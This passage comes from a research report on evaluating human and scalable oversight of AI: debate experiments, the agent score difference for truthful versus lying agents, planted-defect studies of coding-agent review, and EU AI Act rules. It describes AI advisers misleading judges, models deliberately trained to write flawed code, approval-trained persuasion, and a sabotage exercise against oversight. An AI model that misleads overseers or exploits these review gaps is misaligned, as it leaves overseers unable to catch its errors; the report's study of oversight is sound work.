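|---|---|
| The question alone | 55% |
| One case, for the wrong answer half of the time | 60% |
| Both cases, without rebuttals | 74% |
| A debate | 78% |

Of the 18-point difference between the second and fourth rows, 14 points come from seeing both cases and only 4 from the rebuttals. Researchers who compared only those two rows would therefore overstate what debate adds. The texts also need to be equally long, or the judge in the debate may receive more evidence.

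The effect of seeing more evidence can't be fully separated from the effect of rebuttal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that when people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can notice the omission and quote the missing passage. Someone who wrote the opposing case without seeing the misleading argument might not have included that passage.

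Rahman and colleagues had no such control, so their experiment can't show how much the rebuttals contributed. Two models that classified the arguments both found conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, but found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7–8%. This suggests that judges benefited mainly from evidence on both sides, but the classification isn't conclusive because a debater can also use conflicting evidence to refute a specific claim.

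### Criticism that the judge can check

Critique is a simpler form of help than debate. One model answers, another points out faults in the answer, and the evaluator decides whether the faults are real. The critic may be wrong too. Khan and colleagues describe debate as a way to deal with this, because the first model can criticise the criticism.

A critic is most useful when the evaluator can check its claims without trusting it. If the critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, the evaluator can run the program on that input herself. Evaluators in the pilot study by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so one well-chosen input from a critic could have exposed an error that all of their tests missed. For the reading questions, software can confirm that a quotation appears in the story, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the quotation means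 what the critic claims.

Some evidence suggests that models in 2024 had difficulty producing useful criticism. Khan and colleagues had one model criticise a debater's arguments so that the debater could revise them. The revised arguments were less persuasive than the best of several unrevised attempts. The researchers infer that writing useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument. But the criticism was meant to make arguments more persuasive, so the result doesn't show how well the models could help a person find errors.

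Wen and colleagues also note that most studies of such assistance haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds obvious faults may raise an evaluator's average accuracy without helping her judge the answers most likely to fool her.

### The agent score difference

Judges can be very accurate even when a method gives them no way to detect false answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so its judge would be right just as often, but the judge would also believe a model that lied.

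Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much a method favours a truthful model over a lying one. They call the model that argues the agent, and run the method twice for each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

*ASD = ln(p₁) − ln(p₀)*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, *p₁* is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and *p₀* is the probability she gives to the false answer after the agent argues for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1.

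Suppose the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. The truthful agent's score is ln(0.8), or −0.22, and the lying agent's is ln(0.6), or −0.51. The ASD is the difference, 0.29, so the agent is more persuasive when it tells the truth. An ASD of 0 means lying works as well as telling the truth, and a negative ASD means lying works better. OpenTrust has an ASD of 0 because the judge gives both agents' answers a probability of 1.

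The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough comparison with human judges. It uses the share of judges who chose each answer instead of their average credence, so the scores are only approximate:

| Situation | Judges who accept the true answer | Judges who accept the false answer | Approximate ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Single adviser | 84% | 63% | 0.29 |
| No help | 62% | 38% | 0.49 |
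| Debate | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |

The third row shows the score of an agent that can't influence the judge and succeeds only when she already agrees with it. The single adviser scores lower. When it was right, judges reached the truth more often than they did alone, but it also made lying much more successful. Unlike judge accuracy, the ASD doesn't depend on how often the adviser is right.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same order in a small test. They used 100 school mathematics problems, gave some of the agents a calculator, and had a small model, GPT-4o mini, act as judge. The judge did best with debate, and did worse with a single adviser it could question than with no help. It did better with a single argument and no conversation than with the adviser, which suggests that the conversation gave the adviser more opportunities to mislead. The test used only one weak model as judge,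 so it doesn't show that questioning an adviser would make a person's judgments worse.

The ASD can be high even when the judge has learned little. If she gives the true answer a probability of 0.02 after hearing a truthful agent, and the false answer 0.01 after hearing a lying one, the ASD is 0.69, more than twice the score in the example above, although she barely believes either agent. The ASD measures the incentive to be truthful, so researchers also need her accuracy or Brier score to find out what she knows.

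All of these measurements rely on models that argue for false answers because researchers told them to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if such models imitate real dishonesty reasonably well. An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. It applied a probe to the internal numbers of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, and the probe distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly. On the models that Wen and colleagues had trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. Debate might have a similar weakness if a model's errors came from its training rather than from an instruction, particularly if both debaters had learned the same errors.

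## What should an evaluation of oversight measure?

A model's accuracy doesn't show how well anyone oversees it. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 outputs. One overseer accepts them all. Another accepts 85 of the right ones and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones:

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Errors caught | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
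| Accepted outputs that are right | 90% | 97% |

The overseer who accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions out of 100 without contributing anything. If the model were right 98 times, she would make 98 correct decisions, though her oversight would be just as poor. The overseer who checks stops most of the errors, but her count of correct decisions is only two higher.

With a more accurate model, the overseer who does nothing would score higher on the same count. Suppose the model is right on 990 of 1,000 outputs, and the overseer who checks rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. She catches 7 of the 10 errors but also rejects 55 right outputs, so she makes 942 correct decisions, while the overseer who does nothing makes 990. She falls behind whenever the model is right more than about 93% of the time. Her checking may still be worthwhile if a rejection takes a few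 minutes to resolve and an error could injure someone. An evaluation therefore has to report errors caught and right outputs rejected separately.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps the second system's signs of doubt matched its errors more closely.

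### From information to action

The share of errors an overseer catches doesn't show why she missed the rest. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an overseer needs to prevent harm. Information about the problem must be available, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an action that would work in the time she has.

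One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. If the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist who oversees it can find the error only if she has access to the scan. She has to look at the right area, recognise what she sees as blood, and change the report before the doctors act on it. Each step has its own measure:

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Information available | Share of errors that reach the overseer with enough evidence to reveal them |
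| Noticed | Share of those errors for which she finds or produces that evidence |
| Correctly interpreted | Share of those that she then recognises as errors |
| Acted on | Share of those that she corrects in time |

Each share counts only the errors that got through the previous step, so multiplying the four gives the share of all errors that the overseer corrects. If the shares were 90%, 70%, 80% and 90%, for example, she would correct only about 45% of errors, even though no single share is below 70%. The separate figures also show what to improve, such as access to the relevant records if she never sees them, or training if she misreads them.

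Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They tried out their framework by using it to describe oversight in four fields. In hiring, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other. This suggests the framework is useful for planning, but they didn't test whether using it prevents harm.

Oversight can fail at the first step, when an organisation selects outputs for review. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 topics, using eight setups that differed in details such as the instructions and examples. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied a rule that would send outputs to a human reviewer if the model scored them below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending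 on the setup.

The setup that flagged 0.9% had the model reason before it answered. About 370 of its labels differed from the human ones and would never have reached a reviewer. The program may have read the score at a point before the final answer, so the score may not have reflected the model's confidence in that answer. That would be a fault in the procedure rather than the model. An organisation could easily make the same mistake, and even excellent reviewers couldn't make up for it.

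### An experiment with planted defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the later steps by planting errors. They gave each of 36 people who knew Python six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

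In one task, the code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). They always had the code and the full requirements, so the information was available. The losses came later:

| What participants did | Tasks |
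|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two by inspecting and editing the code directly. Most failures happened because people checked the wrong thing. An evaluation that measured only whether they had done any checking of their own would have scored them at 92%.

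Participants' confidence was a poor warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with each participant's usual ratings. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish successes from failures.

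After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They may have learned to check better, or they may have realised that the study contained hidden defects. Overseers who know they are being tested may do better than they do at work. The share also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general estimate of the share of errors people catch.

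Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If further studies confirm it, tests should include long runs of correct outputs, as real work does, because a test full of errors would keep people unusually alert.

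### What the overseer believes

An overseer who accepts an output with a credence of 0.55 that it is right makes the same decision as one whose credence is 0.99, but she is much closer to catching an error. Researchers can detect the difference by asking for her credence in each output before she reads the system's report on its work and again afterwards. With invented numbers for the 100 outputs, the averages might be:

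| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the 90 right outputs | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Credence in the 10 wrong outputs | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Discernment | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Brier score, if credences equal these averages | 0.085 | 0.078 |

The reports made the wrong outputs more believable and reduced her discernment, yet the Brier score improved. Most of the outputs were right, so raising her confidence in all of them brought most of her credences closer to the truth. If half the outputs had been wrong, the same changes would have worsened the score from 0.27 to 0.36.

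A developer who trained a model to improve overseers' Brier scores could therefore end up rewarding it for persuading them of everything. Records of what convinces overseers could also help someone build a more convincing model, much as Hackenburg and colleagues used predictions of persuasiveness to choose a chatbot's replies. But developers already train models on human approval, so the danger would remain if they refused to measure beliefs, and it would be harder to notice.

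As precautions, developers can report credences in right and wrong outputs separately, keep the results out of training, and replace the test items regularly. In the example, a rule that credence in wrong outputs must not rise would expose the problem. Even then, a company that repeatedly chose the best-scoring version of a model would gradually select for whatever the test failed to detect.

Overseers rarely have time to check everything, so they also need to know where a system is likely to fail. Suppose an overseer can review only 20 of the 100 outputs. A random 20 would contain, on average, two of the ten errors. If she can predict the system well enough to choose 20 that include eight errors, she could catch four times as many. Simulatability tests measure this kind of knowledge, but they should count predicted failures separately, because someone who always predicted success would be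 right 90% of the time.

An evaluation should also test how well overseers work without the system's help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants asked the agent that had written the code to check it or to write the tests. This can find mistakes, but an agent that misunderstood a requirement when writing the code may misunderstand it again when testing. Researchers could hide the system's reports and tools for a random selection of outputs and measure how many fewer errors overseers catch, which would be the Tool-Removal Cost. Repeating the unassisted reviews every few months would show whether the overseers' skill is declining.

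### How people oversee agents at work

At work, people decide for themselves how closely to check an agent. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 programmers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The programmers described setting the agent's limits in advance, planning the task with it, and reviewing the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, perhaps partly because they had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

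To save time in review, many programmers assumed the agent had done what its plan described, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summaries. They also tended to trust the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One programmer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after deciding the lines "looked legit".

Another programmer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But in Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders chose a different one. Those setups all used the same model, so two different agents probably provide a better check, but they could still make the same mistake.

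Not everyone took these shortcuts. One programmer read and approved every line of code that other parts of a system would depend on. Others let agents work freely on prototypes, where errors mattered less. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations. That description is reasonable for low-stakes work, but their interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. An experiment could measure this, for example by planting a fault that contradicts the agent's plan or that the tests don't cover.

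Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment. One described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked, and others checked only whether the finished product ran. Some did this deliberately when the work was unimportant. Others noticed they had stopped paying attention only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. People can report only the lapses they noticed, so interviews probably miss many others.

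Giving people more to read doesn't necessarily help them notice an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the interface listed every step the agent took, with summaries in between, participants still missed small errors that had serious effects.

These weaknesses matter because many organisations rely on people to judge their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. About two-thirds ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so people had regular chances to catch errors, but this doesn't show that they used them.

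Time also limits what overseers can check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 exam or exercise answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A poor result under such conditions may reflect the workload more than the overseers' ability.

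An evaluation of oversight should measure what changes as a result of review as well as how much feedback reviewers write, because even careful review is of little use if nothing happens afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. This feedback changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. New filters and a way to share cases with colleagues made the work more engaging, but the tutors were still unsure whether it had any effect.

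Programmers also had trouble with this last step. Some told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent often failed to recover after a correction, so they had to stop it and start again. They also had to review the code again after each attempted fix, because the agent might have changed something else. To measure whether overseers correct errors, researchers therefore have to check the final result as well as whether somebody objected.

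### Cost, speed and unknown answers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that recruiting skilled participants for experiments is expensive, and that results are hard to compare over time because people's abilities differ. For measuring how AI affects productivity, it suggests asking researchers for their impressions, which is cheaper but less objective. Impressions would be a poor substitute for experiments when measuring oversight, given how confident people were about code with hidden defects.

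Planting errors can considerably reduce how many outputs overseers must review to measure their catch rate, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors rather than the number of outputs. Researchers need roughly 80 errors to estimate a catch rate of around 70% to within 10 percentage points. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, overseers would have to review about 8,000 outputs to encounter that many. Planting two errors a week for each of ten overseers would provide 80 in four weeks.

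This estimate is optimistic because overseers differ in skill, so 80 results from ten people are less certain than 80 independent results would be. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove any the overseers miss before those errors do harm.

Developers may replace a model before a long trial is finished. They could run a small test on each new version, using the same types of task each time, and a larger test when the catch rate falls or the system becomes able to do more damage.

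Language models could stand in for people in early tests, for example to find confusing instructions or choose test items. But a model that stands in for human overseers has to miss the same errors they do, and GPT-4o often disagreed with the human judges in the Covid-19 debates. Researchers should therefore compare the model's judgments with people's on the same outputs before relying on it. A stand-in built on the model being tested might miss the same errors as that model, or find errors that no person would.

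Oversight is hardest to test on outputs that nobody can mark as right or wrong. Researchers can plant faults they know about, or withhold information they have from the overseers, as in the debates where the judge couldn't read the story. They can also wait to see which faults are discovered later. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how closely people reviewed each piece of AI-generated research or code, and later record how many defects it had, how serious they were and how long they took to find.

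Such records need careful interpretation because companies may review the riskiest work most closely, and that work could contain the most defects even if review helps. To measure the effect of review, a company would have to randomly vary how much review each piece of work gets, at least where that is safe. Chan and colleagues also note that faults in scientific papers may be found only much later, and that experts may disagree about what counts as a fault.

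All of these methods test overseers on questions that somebody can eventually answer, and the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can. A system like the human simulator in the vault example would mislead people only where they couldn't check, so a high catch rate on questions they could check would give false reassurance.

### What laws and company policies require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Yorke, this oversight includes detecting anomalies, staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation, interpreting outputs, and overriding or stopping the system. These tasks match most of the chain that Gaube and colleagues describe, and their framework is partly a response to the article. Article 26(2) adds that organisations using such systems must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence,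 training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires a test of what overseers believe. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance. A provider could include errors caught by overseers among these metrics, but the provision doesn't mention them.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, regulators will have few chances to show what evidence of effective oversight they would accept.

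Yorke compared 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services. The closest to a request for evidence about beliefs is a UK testing framework's recommendation to test whether users without technical training can recognise invented facts, bias and irrelevant answers. But the framework also gives an example of a passing standard in which reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, and an overseer who accepts everything would report 100%. The framework is guidance rather than law, and Yorke studied the documents' contents, not whether public bodies follow them.

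In their safety frameworks, developers have treated changes in belief mainly as a danger to the public. OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Assessing this requires evidence about how much a model can change what people believe and do. But a test of persuasive effect would not show whether a company's own overseers can tell a model's true statements from its false ones.

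That ability becomes more important as AI systems do more of AI development. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this change, several of which concern oversight. For one, a company tells an AI system to sabotage research in a closed test environment and records how many attempts the company's oversight catches. This would test people and automated monitors together, so a high score might come entirely from the monitors. Other metrics record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI work and how they describe AI's role in major decisions.

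Chan and colleagues define oversight partly as understanding the research process, but none of the 14 metrics measures what researchers understand. A company that ran the sabotage exercise could test this with little extra work. Before revealing which pieces of work the AI had sabotaged, the company could ask each reviewer how likely it was that someone had tampered with each piece, and what evidence they had.
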